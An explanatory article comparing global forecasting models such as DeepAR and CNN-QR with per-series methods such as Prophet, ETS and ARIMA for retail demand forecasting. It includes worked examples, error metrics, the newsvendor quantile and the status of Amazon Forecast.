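# One forecasting model for all products or one for each: DeepAR, CNN-based quantile forecasting and Prophet compared for demand forecasting

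## What does it mean to fit one model to all products, or one to each?

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of each product customers will want over the coming days, weeks or months. Retailers use the estimates to decide what to order, how much stock to hold and when to cut prices. The forecasts are based on time series, which are sequences of values at regular intervals. Here, each series is the daily or weekly sales of one product at one location. A chain that sells 5,000 products in each of 20 shops has 100,000 such series. Nobody can study that many by hand, so software has to fit the forecasting models.

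A per-series model, often called a local model, is fitted to the history of one series, such as one product's sales, and forecasts only that series. A chain with 100,000 series therefore needs 100,000 models. A global model is fitted to many series together and forecasts each of them. Forecasters call this sharing of data pooling. Prophet, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2017, works per series. DeepAR and the CNN-based quantile forecasters (MQ-CNN and Amazon's CNN-QR) are global neural networks developed at Amazon.

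Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, describe the difference in terms of forecasting functions, which take the observed part of a series and return its future part. A per-series method produces a separate function fᵢ from each series Xᵢ, so the forecast is fᵢ(Xᵢ). A global method uses the whole set of series to produce a single function g, so the forecast is g(Xᵢ). Forecasts still differ between products because their histories differ.

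### Three products

Suppose a shop sells three drinks and forecasts sales with a straight line: next week's sales = a + b × this week's sales. Each pair of neighbouring weeks gives one data point. Coffee and tea each have five weeks of sales, so four points each. Cocoa is new and has three weeks, so two points. The per-series approach fits three lines by least squares, one to each product's points. The global approach puts all ten points into one table and fits one line. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) describes the general form of the global approach, which turns each series into rows of lagged values, stacks the rows from all series into one matrix, and fits one regression to it.

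| Product | Weekly sales so far | Next week, from its own line | Next week, from the shared line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 40, 44, 42, 46, 44 | 43.8 | 44.5 |
| Tea | 20, 18, 22, 20, 20 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Cocoa | 8, 12, 9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |

Products with short sales histories, like cocoa, are the reason to pool data across products. Cocoa's three weeks of sales give only two points to fit, and a line through two points always fits them perfectly. Here the line has a slope of −0.75, so the worse this week's sales are, the better it predicts next week's will be, based on just two chance movements. The shared line is fitted to ten points and predicts that next week will be much like this week, which is a defensible rule for a product with so little data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman see sample size as the one shortcoming of the per-series approach, which otherwise makes the fewest assumptions.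 Single series are short, so even simple models overfit them, and analysts have to compensate by adding prior knowledge by hand.

The shared line misses a pattern in coffee's sales, which have tended to drop back a little after a good week. Coffee's own line has a slope of −0.2 to match, though with only four points this too may be chance. Because the products sell at such different levels, the shared line mostly captures the fact that big sellers stay big. It also has to give two products the same forecast whenever they sold the same amount this week. Using more past weeks of sales, extra inputs such as price or category, and functions more flexible than a line all loosen that constraint. DeepAR and the CNN-based forecasters use all of these.

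The three separate lines have six parameters in total, and the shared line has two. For the chain with 100,000 series, separate lines would have 200,000 parameters and a shared line would still have two, so a global model could be much more complicated and still have fewer parameters than the separate models combined.

### Two distinctions that get mixed up with this one

People often treat the choice between global and per-series models as the same as the choice between neural and statistical ones. In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) think the second distinction is probably tribal: in practice, "statistical" has meant variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" has meant either everything else or a few techniques such as neural networks and random forests. They prefer to classify methods by properties such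 as how they estimate their parameters. The shared line above is a global model without a neural network, and a neural network can also be trained on a single series. Researchers used to train networks mainly on single series, with mixed results. They had more success training them on many related series together, because a network with millions of parameters needs a large training set. Hybrid models share some parameters across series and estimate others separately for each series.

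So when DeepAR beats Prophet on a dataset, the reason could be the network, the pooling, or both. Telling them apart requires testing a third method, such as a global linear model.

A global model shares parameters across series but usually forecasts each series by itself. To forecast tea, it needs this week's tea sales and nothing about coffee. A multivariate model, by contrast, represents how series move together, so it could capture how a price cut on coffee takes sales from tea. In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) forecast electricity load at more than a hundred points of a US grid. They describe a global model as differing from a per-series one only in training and indistinguishable from it when forecasting. They also warn against confusing global models with pretrained "foundation" models, which are trained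 on very large collections of unrelated series from other sources.

Popular per-series software refits every model each time it forecasts, while a company can train a global model once a month and run it daily. Januschowski and colleagues timed both approaches on weekly retail data. A standard exponential smoothing program took about 30 milliseconds per series to fit and forecast, while DeepAR took about an hour to train and then 100 milliseconds per series on a laptop. Processing 100,000 series one after another would therefore take roughly 50 minutes with exponential smoothing and nearly four hours with DeepAR, a smaller gap than the network's size might suggest.

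### The classical per-series methods

Exponential smoothing dates from the 1950s, and Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, still called it the most popular forecasting method in business. The simplest version keeps one number per product, the level, and corrects it after each period by a fraction α of the latest forecast error. If the level is 44, this week's sales are 50 and α is 0.3, the new level is 44 + 0.3 × 6 = 45.8, which is also the forecast for next week. The closer α is to 1, the more the level changes in response to the latest sales. Fuller versions also include a trend and a seasonal pattern, which they correct in the same way. The method is usually abbreviated as ETS, for error, trend, seasonal. *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, adds a probability distribution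 for the errors, which gives a prediction interval as well as a single figure.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models the correlation between a series and its own past. It first differences the series, replacing each value with the change since the week before, or since the same week last year, until the series fluctuates around a steady mean. It then predicts the next difference as a weighted sum of recent differences and recent forecast errors. In the notation ARIMA(p, d, q), p is the number of past values in the sum, d the number of rounds of differencing and q the number of past errors. OTexts' *ARIMA models* describes ARIMA and exponential smoothing as the two most widely used approaches to forecasting, and as complementary. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* calls it a myth that ARIMA is the more general of the two, because only the linear exponential smoothing models are special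 cases of it.

### Sales, demand and the size of the order

All of these methods take sales as their input, and sales can fall short of demand. If customers want 10 jars a day and the shop has none for two days of the week, it records 50 sales when customers wanted 70 jars. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a sold-out item as its example of a gap in the data in *Handling Missing Values*, and warns elsewhere that zero sales of an unavailable item need not mean that customers had lost interest. *Forecasting with missing data and stockouts*, from the planning-software maker frePPLe, compares two items with identical histories. For one item, the user leaves the stockout in as zeros, and the forecast drops markedly; for the other, the user marks those periods as having no data. An uncorrected low forecast can also cause further stockouts because it leads to smaller orders. Whole days without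 stock are easy to mark as missing, but when a shelf empties at noon, the day's sales figure looks ordinary and only the stock records reveal the problem.

Even a perfect forecast of average demand would be the wrong amount to order for most items. Suppose an item costs the shop $5, sells for $14, and fetches $4 in a clearance. Being one unit short loses $9 of margin, and having one unit too many loses $1. The newsvendor rule from operations research, which the online guide *newsvendor problem* states in retail terms, is to stock up to the quantile given by

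shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + leftover cost) = 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9.

The shop should therefore order the amount that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. A forecast of that amount is called a quantile forecast. A forecasting method for stock decisions has to produce either quantile forecasts or a whole distribution from which the shop can read the quantiles.

### Scoring a forecast

Quantile loss, the score for a quantile forecast, weights forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high. For quantile q, demand y and forecast f, the loss is q × (y − f) when the forecast is too low and (1 − q) × (f − y) when it is too high. If q = 0.9 and demand is 100, a forecast of 80 has a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, and a forecast of 120 has a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. This is the same nine-to-one ratio as in the shop example above. Published scores are often twice the loss divided by total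 sales, which changes the scale but not the ranking of methods on the same data. By default, AWS averages the loss over the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, so a method can do well on that average but poorly at the quantile a company uses to set its orders.

For single-figure forecasts, the familiar score is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by that period's sales and averages the results. WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error, divides the sum of absolute errors by the sum of sales. On a seasonal item the two can disagree completely. Here are four months of sunscreen sales with two sets of forecasts:

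| | Sales | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| August | 150 | 160 | 90 |
| January | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| February | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| MAPE | | 129% | 20% |
| WAPE | | 10.5% | 39.7% |

Forecast B misses 140 units in the only months that matter, yet it has a much lower MAPE than A because A was three units out in February, when the shop sold one. If February's sales had been zero, MAPE would have been undefined. The textbook chapter *Error measures* shows that MAPE also favors low forecasts. For rolls of a fair die, which average 3.5, the expected MAPE is 71% for a constant forecast of 3.5 and 52% for a constant forecast of 2.

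WAPE has a different fault. The median forecast minimises absolute error, and for a slow seller the median is often zero. If weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 0.3, forecasting zero every week gives a long-run WAPE of 100%, while forecasting the correct average gives about 148%. Squared error does not have this fault. A WAPE computed over a whole catalogue also mostly reflects the big sellers.

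Scaled errors can be compared across products with different sales volumes. Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). It divides a method's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error that a naive forecast, "same as last week", would have made on the training history. Coffee's week-to-week changes were 4, 2, 4 and 2, which average 3, so a model with a mean absolute error of 2.4 on later weeks has a MASE of 0.8. A value above 1 doesn't prove a model is bad, because the numerator may come from forecasts many weeks ahead, while the denominator comes from forecasts only one week ahead. The baseline can also vary. Triebe and colleagues, for example, based theirs on the load 48 hours earlier. MASE is a multiple of mean absolute error, so it also favours forecasting zero for slow sellers.

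Any of these scores should come from a backtest, which makes a forecast from a past date using only the data available then and compares it with what followed. Repeating this from several dates reduces the risk that one unusual month decides the result, though AWS uses a single test window unless the user asks for more. With a global model, the cut-off date must be the same for every series. If the training data include tea sales for December, the model has already been trained on the Christmas rush it has to forecast for coffee. The choice of competing models matters as much as the dates. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes papers at leading AI conferences that test long-range forecasts of seasonal series against models with no seasonal component.

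### Amazon Forecast

Amazon Forecast, a cloud service that AWS launched in August 2019, offered DeepAR+ (its own version of DeepAR), CNN-QR and Prophet alongside ARIMA, ETS and NPTS, a baseline that samples from an item's past values. AWS's *Amazon Forecast Algorithms* recommends CNN-QR and DeepAR+ for datasets with hundreds of series, ARIMA and ETS for simple datasets with under 100, and Prophet for strong seasonality with several seasons of history. It gives no test results to support this advice. DeepAR+, CNN-QR and Prophet all accept covariates with known future values, such as planned promotions, but only the two neural networks accept item metadata such as brand or colour, and only CNN-QR can use a covariate whose future values are unknown.

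AWS closed Amazon Forecast to new customers on July 29, 2024. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) reproduces AWS's lists as of July 3, 2026, which put Amazon Forecast under "maintenance". In mid-November, it was still not on AWS's *Services in Sunset*, the list of services with a set end date.

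The product is no longer sold, but its algorithms are still available. AWS's *Algorithms support for time-series forecasting* lists the same six for SageMaker, its general machine-learning platform, where the Autopilot tool trains all of them and combines their forecasts. Since June 2024, users of SageMaker Canvas, the version for people who do not write code, have been able to choose any subset of the algorithms and compare the resulting models on a leaderboard, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas announces new capabilities for time series forecasting models* (2024).

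## How does Prophet forecast a product from its own history?

Prophet fits a curve to a product's past sales and extends the curve into the future. Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham developed it at Facebook. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, write the curve as a sum of parts:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is sales at time t, g(t) is the trend, s(t) is the seasonal pattern and h(t) is the effect of holidays. The error ε(t) is what the other terms don't explain, which the model treats as normally distributed noise. In this basic form, the only input is the date.

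Suppose a shop has sold a brand of biscuits for exactly five calendar years, so it has 60 monthly sales figures.

### The trend

The default trend is a straight line that can bend at certain dates, called changepoints:

g(t) = (k + Σδⱼ) × t + (m − Σsⱼδⱼ)

The starting slope is k, the starting level is m, and δⱼ is the change in slope at date sⱼ. Both sums run over the changepoints up to time t, and the second one stops the line from jumping where it bends. Say biscuit sales start at 40 packs, grow by 2 packs a month for two years and then by 0.5 a month. Then k = 2, m = 40 and the slope changes once, by −1.5 at month 24. At month 72, a year past the end of the data, the trend is 0.5 × 72 + 40 + 36 = 112 packs.

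Users can enter the changepoints themselves, such as the date of a product relaunch. Otherwise Prophet places 25 potential changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history, according to Facebook's *Trend Changepoints*. For the biscuits, that is one about every two months until month 48. Prophet places none in the last 20%, so that a few odd months at the end don't produce a new trend.

A line with 25 unrestricted bends would follow short-term fluctuations in the data. To prevent this, Prophet puts a Laplace prior, a probability distribution with a sharp peak at zero, on each change in slope, δⱼ. The prior acts as a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the change, so a bend has to improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. A penalty on the squared size would be close to zero for tiny changes and would tend to leave many small bends. The width of the prior, τ, is 0.05 by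 default. A larger τ gives a more flexible trend, and as τ approaches zero the trend becomes one straight line.

Prophet also has a logistic trend for growth that levels off. Its basic form is g(t) = C / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))), which rises fastest at t = m, when it is halfway to the ceiling C. The ceiling can change over time, and the growth rate k can change at changepoints as before. Prophet doesn't estimate C, so the user has to supply it. Taylor and Letham's example is the number of Facebook users in an area, which cannot exceed the number of people with internet access.

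### Seasons, holidays and prices

Prophet builds the seasonal pattern from sine and cosine waves (a Fourier series):

s(t) = Σ [aₙ cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ sin(2πnt/P)], for n = 1 to N

P is the length of the cycle, 365.25 days for a year or 7 for a week. The first pair of waves completes one cycle per period, the second pair two, and so on. With more pairs, the model can fit sharper changes but overfits more easily. By default, Prophet uses ten pairs for the year and three for the week, which gives 20 yearly and six weekly coefficients. Each coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero.

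The fastest of the ten yearly waves takes more than a month to complete a cycle, so the yearly curve cannot produce a one-day spike. Prophet therefore has a separate term for holidays. The user lists each holiday's past and future dates, which can change from year to year, as Easter's do. Prophet estimates one number for the holiday's effect and adds it to the forecast on those dates. Days around the holiday can have separate effects.

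Weekly or monthly data can leave out a holiday's date, and Prophet then ignores the holiday, according to Facebook's *Sub-daily data*. If the shop dates its monthly totals to the first of the month, an Easter on April 5 has no effect until the user moves it to April 1.

Prophet can include price and promotions as added regressors. Taylor and Letham (2024), in *Package 'prophet'*, describe a function that takes an extra column of data and estimates a coefficient for it, again with a normal prior. The column must also cover the forecast period, so the shop has to know its future promotions or forecast them. Suppose December adds 30 packs of biscuits and a promotion adds 15. The forecast for month 72, a December with a planned promotion, is 112 + 30 + 15 = 157 packs.

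Prophet estimates those 15 packs only from the biscuits' own past promotions. If there were only two, the estimate depends on two months of sales, even if the shop has promoted other biscuits fifty times. By default, effects are also fixed amounts, so December adds 30 packs whether the trend is 50 or 500. For a product whose sales have grown a lot, the user can switch to multiplicative effects, which are percentages of the trend.

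### Fitting the curve

Prophet chooses the parameter values that are most probable given both the data and the priors, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori estimate. For a given noise level σ, and leaving out the weak priors on k and m, this means minimizing

Σ(y − curve)² / 2σ² + Σ|δⱼ| / τ + Σβᵢ² / 2w²

where the βᵢ are the seasonal coefficients and w is the width of their prior, 10 by default. In the rescaled units that Prophet works in, a slope change of 0.5 costs 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, while a seasonal coefficient of 0.5 costs about 0.001. The defaults therefore restrain the trend firmly and the seasonal pattern hardly at all. In Taylor and Letham's own example, the model slightly overfitted the yearly pattern when it had one year of data.

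Stan, an open-source program for statistical models, does the optimization. Taylor and Letham (2017) report in their launch announcement, *Prophet*, that this takes under a second per series. Users can instead have Stan sample the whole range of plausible parameter values, which takes a few minutes.

For a monthly series with the default linear trend and yearly seasonality, which Prophet fits automatically once the history covers two years, the parameters are:

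| Part of the model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Starting slope and level | 2 |
| Changes in slope | 25 |
| Yearly seasonality | 20 |
| Noise level | 1 |
| Total | 48 |

Prophet estimates these 48 parameters from 60 monthly sales figures for the biscuits, and it would have only 36 figures for a product with three years of sales. By comparison, an exponential smoothing model with a trend and monthly seasonality has 17 parameters. For a chain with 100,000 series, Prophet would estimate 4.8 million parameters.

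The parameter count overstates the model's freedom, because the Laplace prior keeps most of the 25 slope changes close to zero. Monthly data can't determine all 20 seasonal coefficients, because they show the yearly curve at only 12 points, and 11 numbers plus an average are enough to describe any pattern over 12 points. The fitted curve can therefore swing wildly between those points. Facebook advises making only monthly forecasts from monthly data, or replacing the waves with a separate indicator for each month. Taylor and Letham's announcement recommended Prophet for hourly, daily or weekly data and did not mention monthly data.

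### Prediction intervals

To get a range around the forecast, Prophet simulates 1,000 possible futures. If the history has T periods and S potential changepoints, the slope changes in each future period with probability S/T. Prophet draws the size of each change from a Laplace distribution whose width is the average absolute slope change in the history. It then adds random noise. The default interval contains the middle 80% of the simulated values, so its upper end is the 90% quantile that the shop in the newsvendor example needs.

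The biscuits show a weakness in this method. Their trend had one large slope change, −1.5, and 24 of about zero, so the average size was 0.06. Prophet therefore simulates frequent small changes, about five in the next year, each typically around 0.06. After 12 months, the simulated trends differ from the forecast by only one or two packs. If another slowdown of 1.5 came at the start of the year, the forecast would be 18 packs off by the end, but the chance that a simulated change is that large is about one in 70 billion.

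Taylor and Letham call it a fairly strong assumption that the trend will keep changing as it has in the past, so they don't expect the intervals to have exact coverage. They see the intervals mainly as a guide to the level of uncertainty and a warning of overfitting, since a trend that bends a lot in the history produces wide intervals. The default intervals also leave out uncertainty about the seasonal, holiday and promotion effects. The shop has data for only five Decembers, so its estimate of the December effect could easily be wrong, but the interval is calculated as if the estimate were exact. A shop that orders up to the 90% quantile is therefore likely to run out more than one time in ten. Sampling the parameters with Stan includes this missing uncertainty but takes more computing time. Vangja, a newer library in the style of Prophet, bases its intervals on the model's past errors,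 which takes less computation.

### What curve fitting gives up

Taylor and Letham describe their method as curve fitting and acknowledge that it gives up some important advantages of models such as ARIMA, which represent how each value depends on earlier ones. Suppose biscuit sales are 10 packs above the original forecast for three months in a row. Simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 would raise its forecast by 3 packs, then 2.1, then 1.5, for a total of 6.6. Prophet treats the three errors as unrelated noise. Refitting the model includes the new data, but they are only three points out of 60, and the trend has no changepoint in the last 12 months, so it cannot change slope there. One of the example forecasts in *Forecasting at Scale* misses a recent change of trend for this reason, and the model picks it up only with three more months of data.

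Prophet can fit a history with gaps, so a shop can delete the days when biscuits were out of stock without filling in the missing values. The model can also include several overlapping seasonal cycles, and the shop can plot each part of the forecast separately and discuss it with someone who knows the product.

By forecasting "at scale", Taylor and Letham mean many people making many kinds of forecasts, often without training. They say that computing power was not the difficulty. To improve an ARIMA forecast, an analyst has to choose the number of lags and rounds of differencing. With Prophet, the analyst can enter a market size, a launch date or a list of holidays, or change one setting to make the trend more flexible. Software backtests every forecast against simple baselines and flags the ones that need attention. For instance, if all methods miss badly on one date, the value on that date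 is probably an outlier, and the analyst can remove it.

Taylor and Letham had only anecdotal evidence that such adjustments improve accuracy. A retailer's bigger obstacle is the number of products. If a chain with 100,000 series flagged 1% of them, its analysts would have 1,000 forecasts to inspect, and the other 99,000 would use the default settings.

### Tests against other per-series methods

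*Forecasting at Scale* contains one test, on the daily number of events that users created on Facebook. Taylor and Letham made forecasts from nine dates, one per quarter, and measured the percentage error up to 180 days ahead. Prophet with default settings had the lowest error at every horizon. The competitors were automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a seasonal naive forecast (the value from the same weekday a week earlier) and TBATS, an exponential smoothing variant for several seasonal cycles. However, the result comes from a single series with a deep dip every Christmas, and TBATS was the only competitor with a yearly cycle. The automatic ARIMA model captured no seasonality.

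A broader test came from LinkedIn, where Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Greykite*, compared Prophet with seasonal ARIMA and their own model, Silverkite. They used public data on electricity, traffic, bike hire, web visits and similar subjects, and moved the forecast date forward up to 365 days in turn. The scores are average MASE, where lower is better:

| Data | Horizon | Prophet | Seasonal ARIMA | Silverkite |
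|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 1 hour | 2.047 | 1.178 | 0.741 |
| Hourly | 24 hours | 2.034 | 3.429 | 0.945 |
| Daily | 1 day | 1.527 | 1.358 | 0.940 |
| Daily | 7 days | 1.539 | 1.515 | 1.097 |
| Daily | 30 days | 1.575 | 1.705 | 1.251 |
| Monthly | 1 month | 1.289 | 0.303 | 0.333 |
| Monthly | 12 months | 1.292 | 0.724 | 0.579 |

Prophet's error is almost the same for tomorrow as for a month ahead, as one would expect from a model that doesn't use how far yesterday's sales were from the curve. ARIMA is more accurate at short horizons, but Prophet is more accurate at 24 hours and at 30 days. Silverkite's lead deserves some caution because its developers ran the test. The monthly rows cover only two series, and one is sunspots, which follow a cycle of about 11 years that Prophet's yearly waves can't represent.

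Prophet also performed worst in a test on Australian cement production. *Advanced forecasting methods*, a set of notes on a textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, fits three models to quarterly data from 1988 to 2007 and forecasts the next two and a half years. The root mean squared error was 216 for ARIMA, 222 for exponential smoothing and 247 for Prophet. Again, the test covers only one series and one forecast date.

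According to a longer critique on Data Science Central, favourable write-ups of Prophet rarely compare it with anything. The critique cites a benchmark by the forecasting researcher Nikolaos Kourentzes in which Prophet's results were 16% to 44% worse than those of exponential smoothing. Taylor and Letham's paper does include comparisons, contrary to the critique, but on only one series, which is not much support for a general-purpose tool. In announcing Prophet, they also claimed, without giving figures, that its default forecasts were often as accurate as those of skilled forecasters.

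In the week of Prophet's launch, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested in a blog post, *Facebook's Prophet uses Stan* (2017), that it would struggle with a famous series of annual lynx numbers in Canada, which rise and fall without a fixed period. A reader tested this and found that Prophet's root mean squared error was 2,194, against 1,480 for a simple predator-prey model. Another reader warned that Prophet would greatly understate the uncertainty in its long-range forecasts of any series that drifts at random. Prophet's developers agreed, and added that it was very likely to overfit such series. They also accepted that a modeller could probably do better on any particular problem by writing a model for it, but replied that Prophet was mostly for people without the time or skill to do that.

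This is a fair answer to the lynx example but a weaker one to the benchmarks, because automatic exponential smoothing takes no more skill to use than Prophet. None of these tests measures how much an informed analyst could improve the forecasts by adjusting the model. They show roughly what to expect from the default settings, although none of the series is a product's sales in a shop. On that evidence, Prophet is a reasonable choice for forecasting daily data with strong yearly patterns a month or more ahead, but a poor choice for planning next week's order.

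### The software in 2026, and its successors

Prophet is still actively maintained. PyPI's *Prophet*, the listing in Python's public package index, shows version 1.5.0, dated October 5, 2026. On CRAN, the main package archive for the statistical language R, version 1.1.7 appeared on January 22, 2026, after almost five years without a release. Duong, Taylor and Letham's *prophet* (2026) lists Cuong Duong as its maintainer, a role Taylor held earlier. The *prophet* page on R Observatory, which tracks R packages, shows activity in the code repository as late as October 13 and 450 open issues. The package descriptions still present the same additive model of trend, seasonality and holidays, so the older tests remain relevant.

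Prophet's main successors add inputs that its curve fitting leaves out. NeuralProphet keeps Prophet's separate, readable parts and adds autoregression, which uses recent values of the series as inputs. Meta AI's *NeuralProphet* gives the example of a sudden rise in server load, which may well continue for a while and so should raise the next forecasts. NeuralProphet also accepts lagged covariates, which are past values of other series. For example, a shop could use last week's website visits without having to know next week's.

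Silverkite also has autoregression, and it lets the seasonal pattern change at changepoints. Its forecast intervals can differ in width between weekdays and weekends, for example, whereas Prophet estimates a single noise level for the whole series. Hosseini and colleagues report that Silverkite's error on LinkedIn's revenue figures was 75% lower than Prophet's. Autoregression complicates longer forecasts, because the forecast for the week after next depends on next week's sales, which aren't known yet. Silverkite simulates the missing sales and uses them as inputs, as DeepAR does when it forecasts more than one period ahead.

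## How does DeepAR learn one network from all products?

David Salinas, Valentin Flunkert and Jan Gasthaus first described DeepAR in 2017. The shared network uses a product's recent sales to estimate a probability distribution for its sales in the next period. To forecast further ahead, the software draws a random value from that distribution and feeds it back into the network as if it were a real sales figure.

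### From past sales to a distribution

DeepAR's network is recurrent, which means that it processes a series one period at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each period to the next. For product i in week t, the calculation is

hᵢ,ₜ = LSTM(hᵢ,ₜ₋₁, zᵢ,ₜ₋₁, xᵢ,ₜ)

where h is the hidden state, z is sales and x is the set of covariates. These can include the time of year, a planned promotion and the product's age. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. The effect of a sudden jump in sales can therefore disappear from the state within a week or last for months, depending on the network's weights.

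All products share the same weights, but each has its own hidden state, which summarises its history. The default network in AWS's *DeepAR Hyperparameters* has two layers of 40 cells. With 20 inputs, it has roughly 23,000 weights for the whole catalogue, while Prophet has 4.8 million parameters for 100,000 series.

A final layer turns the hidden state into the parameters of a distribution, which the developers call the likelihood. For data that can take any value, such as electricity use, they chose the Gaussian (normal) distribution, so the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. For sales counts, they chose the negative binomial distribution, with mean μ and shape parameter α. Its variance is μ + αμ², so a larger α allows more erratic sales.

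Suppose a supermarket sells an average of two jars of saffron a week, with a variance of 4. A normal distribution with this mean and variance gives a 16% chance of selling fewer than zero jars. The negative binomial with α = 0.5 has the same mean and variance but allows only whole numbers from zero up. It gives a 25% chance of selling nothing, and its 90% quantile is five jars.

### Training on windows from every product

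The software trains the network on short windows drawn at random from the sales histories. Each window has a context part, which the network uses as input, followed by a prediction part, which it has to forecast. With eight weeks of context and a four-week horizon, a product with 104 weeks of sales has 93 possible windows, and 100,000 such products have 9.3 million. The windows overlap, so they contain much less information than 9.3 million independent examples would, but there are still far more of them than any one product could provide.

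Training maximizes the likelihood, the probability that the network's distributions gave to the sales that followed. Say the shop sold five jars of saffron in a week for which the network had forecast a mean of 2 with α = 0.5. That distribution gives five jars a probability of 4.7%, while a mean of 4 with the same α would have given 8.8%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 3.06 for the first forecast and 2.43 for the second. The training program adds up the losses over many windows, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total, and repeats with new windows. A change that improves the forecast for saffron but worsens the forecasts for a hundred other products will raise the total, so the shared weights tend to capture patterns that many products have in common.

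During training, the network receives the previous week's actual sales as the input for each week. When forecasting, it receives simulated sales instead after the first week. This mismatch can let errors build up in text generation, but DeepAR's developers saw no such harm in their forecasting tests, and mixing simulated values into the training inputs brought no notable improvement. MQ-CNN avoids the mismatch by forecasting all the weeks at once.

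### Simulating the future

To forecast a product's sales, the software first runs the network over the product's recent history to obtain the current hidden state. The network then outputs a distribution for next week's sales, and the software draws one value from it, say three jars. It feeds this value back into the network as the previous week's sales to get a distribution for the week after, and repeats these steps until the end of the horizon. The drawn values form one sample path, which is a single possible future. The software generates a few hundred paths this way, and the 90% quantile for any week is the value that 90% of the paths stay below in that week.

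The shop often needs a quantile of total demand over several weeks. If a supplier delivers every four weeks, for example, each order has to cover four weeks of demand, and adding up the four weekly quantiles usually gives the wrong answer. Suppose demand in each week is roughly normal, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The 90% quantile for one week is 16.4, and four of these add up to 65.6. But if the weeks are independent, high and low weeks partly cancel out, and the 90% quantile of the total is only 52.8. The sum of 65.6 is correct only if demand is always equally high or low in all four weeks.

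Most products are somewhere in between. Unlike weekly distributions alone, sample paths show where, because each week's draw depends on the earlier draws. The shop adds up the four weeks in each path and takes the 90% quantile of the totals. To test how much this matters on Amazon sales, the developers shuffled each week's simulated values among the paths, which left every weekly distribution unchanged but broke the link between weeks. The quantile loss at 90% for nine-week totals rose by 10%.

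Simulation is slow because the network has to run once per path for every period in the horizon. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of forecasting methods for sparse sales, used only 200 paths per series from DeepAR, the software's default, but 10,000 samples from simpler networks that output the whole horizon in one step. Only about two of 200 paths are above the 99% quantile, so an estimate of that quantile depends heavily on chance.

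### Two jars and 2,000 cartons

The same supermarket sells an average of 2,000 cartons of milk a week. The values in an LSTM's hidden state are always between −1 and 1, so a network that forecasts saffron well would have trouble producing 2,000 from the same weights. DeepAR therefore gives each product a scale factor, νᵢ, equal to 1 plus the product's average sales in the context part of the window. It divides the sales inputs by νᵢ and multiplies the network's estimate of the mean by νᵢ.

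| | Saffron | Milk |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly sales | 2 | 2,000 |
| Scale factor | 3 | 2,001 |
| Input after an average week | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Input after a week of double sales | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Network output for a forecast of average sales | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The network now works with numbers of similar size for both products, and what it has learned about a doubling of milk sales can also apply to saffron.

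The shape parameter α also needs scaling, so DeepAR divides the network's estimate of it by the square root of νᵢ. If the estimate is 1 for both products, saffron gets α = 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 2.1 jars, or 104% of its mean. Milk gets α = 0.022 and a standard deviation of about 302 cartons, or 15% of its mean. If milk had saffron's α, its standard deviation would be 1,520 cartons, which is far too much for a product that thousands of people buy every week. The square root is a rule of thumb, and the network can adjust its estimate for products that don't fit it.

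Adding 1 to the average helps with very slow sellers. Damato and colleagues point out that average sales alone make a poor scale factor for sparse series, because dividing by a number far below one inflates the occasional sale. A spice that sells one jar every 20 weeks averages 0.05 a week, so that single sale would enter the network as 20, whereas with DeepAR's factor of 1.05 it enters as 0.95.

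A catalogue has few products like milk and many like saffron, which is a second problem that scaling doesn't solve. If there are 1,000 slow sellers for each fast one and the software picks training windows evenly, only 0.1% of them come from fast sellers. The network would learn little about the products that sell the most. DeepAR instead picks windows in proportion to the scale factor, so it picks milk 667 times as often as saffron (2,001 ÷ 3). One fast seller among 1,000 slow ones then supplies 2,001 ÷ (2,001 + 3,000) = 40% of the windows. This suits a company that judges its forecasts by a catalogue-wide WAPE, but one that mainly needs good forecasts for its slow sellers may prefer a more even selection.

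### Item embeddings

In late May, a shop sells 50 tubs of ice cream and 50 tins of soup a week, and sales of both have been flat for two months. A network that uses only recent sales and the date has to give them the same forecast for June. According to AWS's *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm*, a model trained without categories or other covariates depends only on the shape of a series, not on which product it is.

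DeepAR can distinguish the two products with an embedding, a short list of numbers for each category that is learned during training along with the other weights. The network receives these numbers as input in every period. If frozen desserts have sold better each summer, training will give their embedding values that raise the network's June forecasts. Categories with similar sales patterns tend to get similar embeddings.

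A product can have several categories, such as type and colour. In AWS's example, a model trained on red shoes and blue dresses can forecast blue shoes, because it has an embedding for each type and each colour. It can't forecast products in a category that was missing from the training data.

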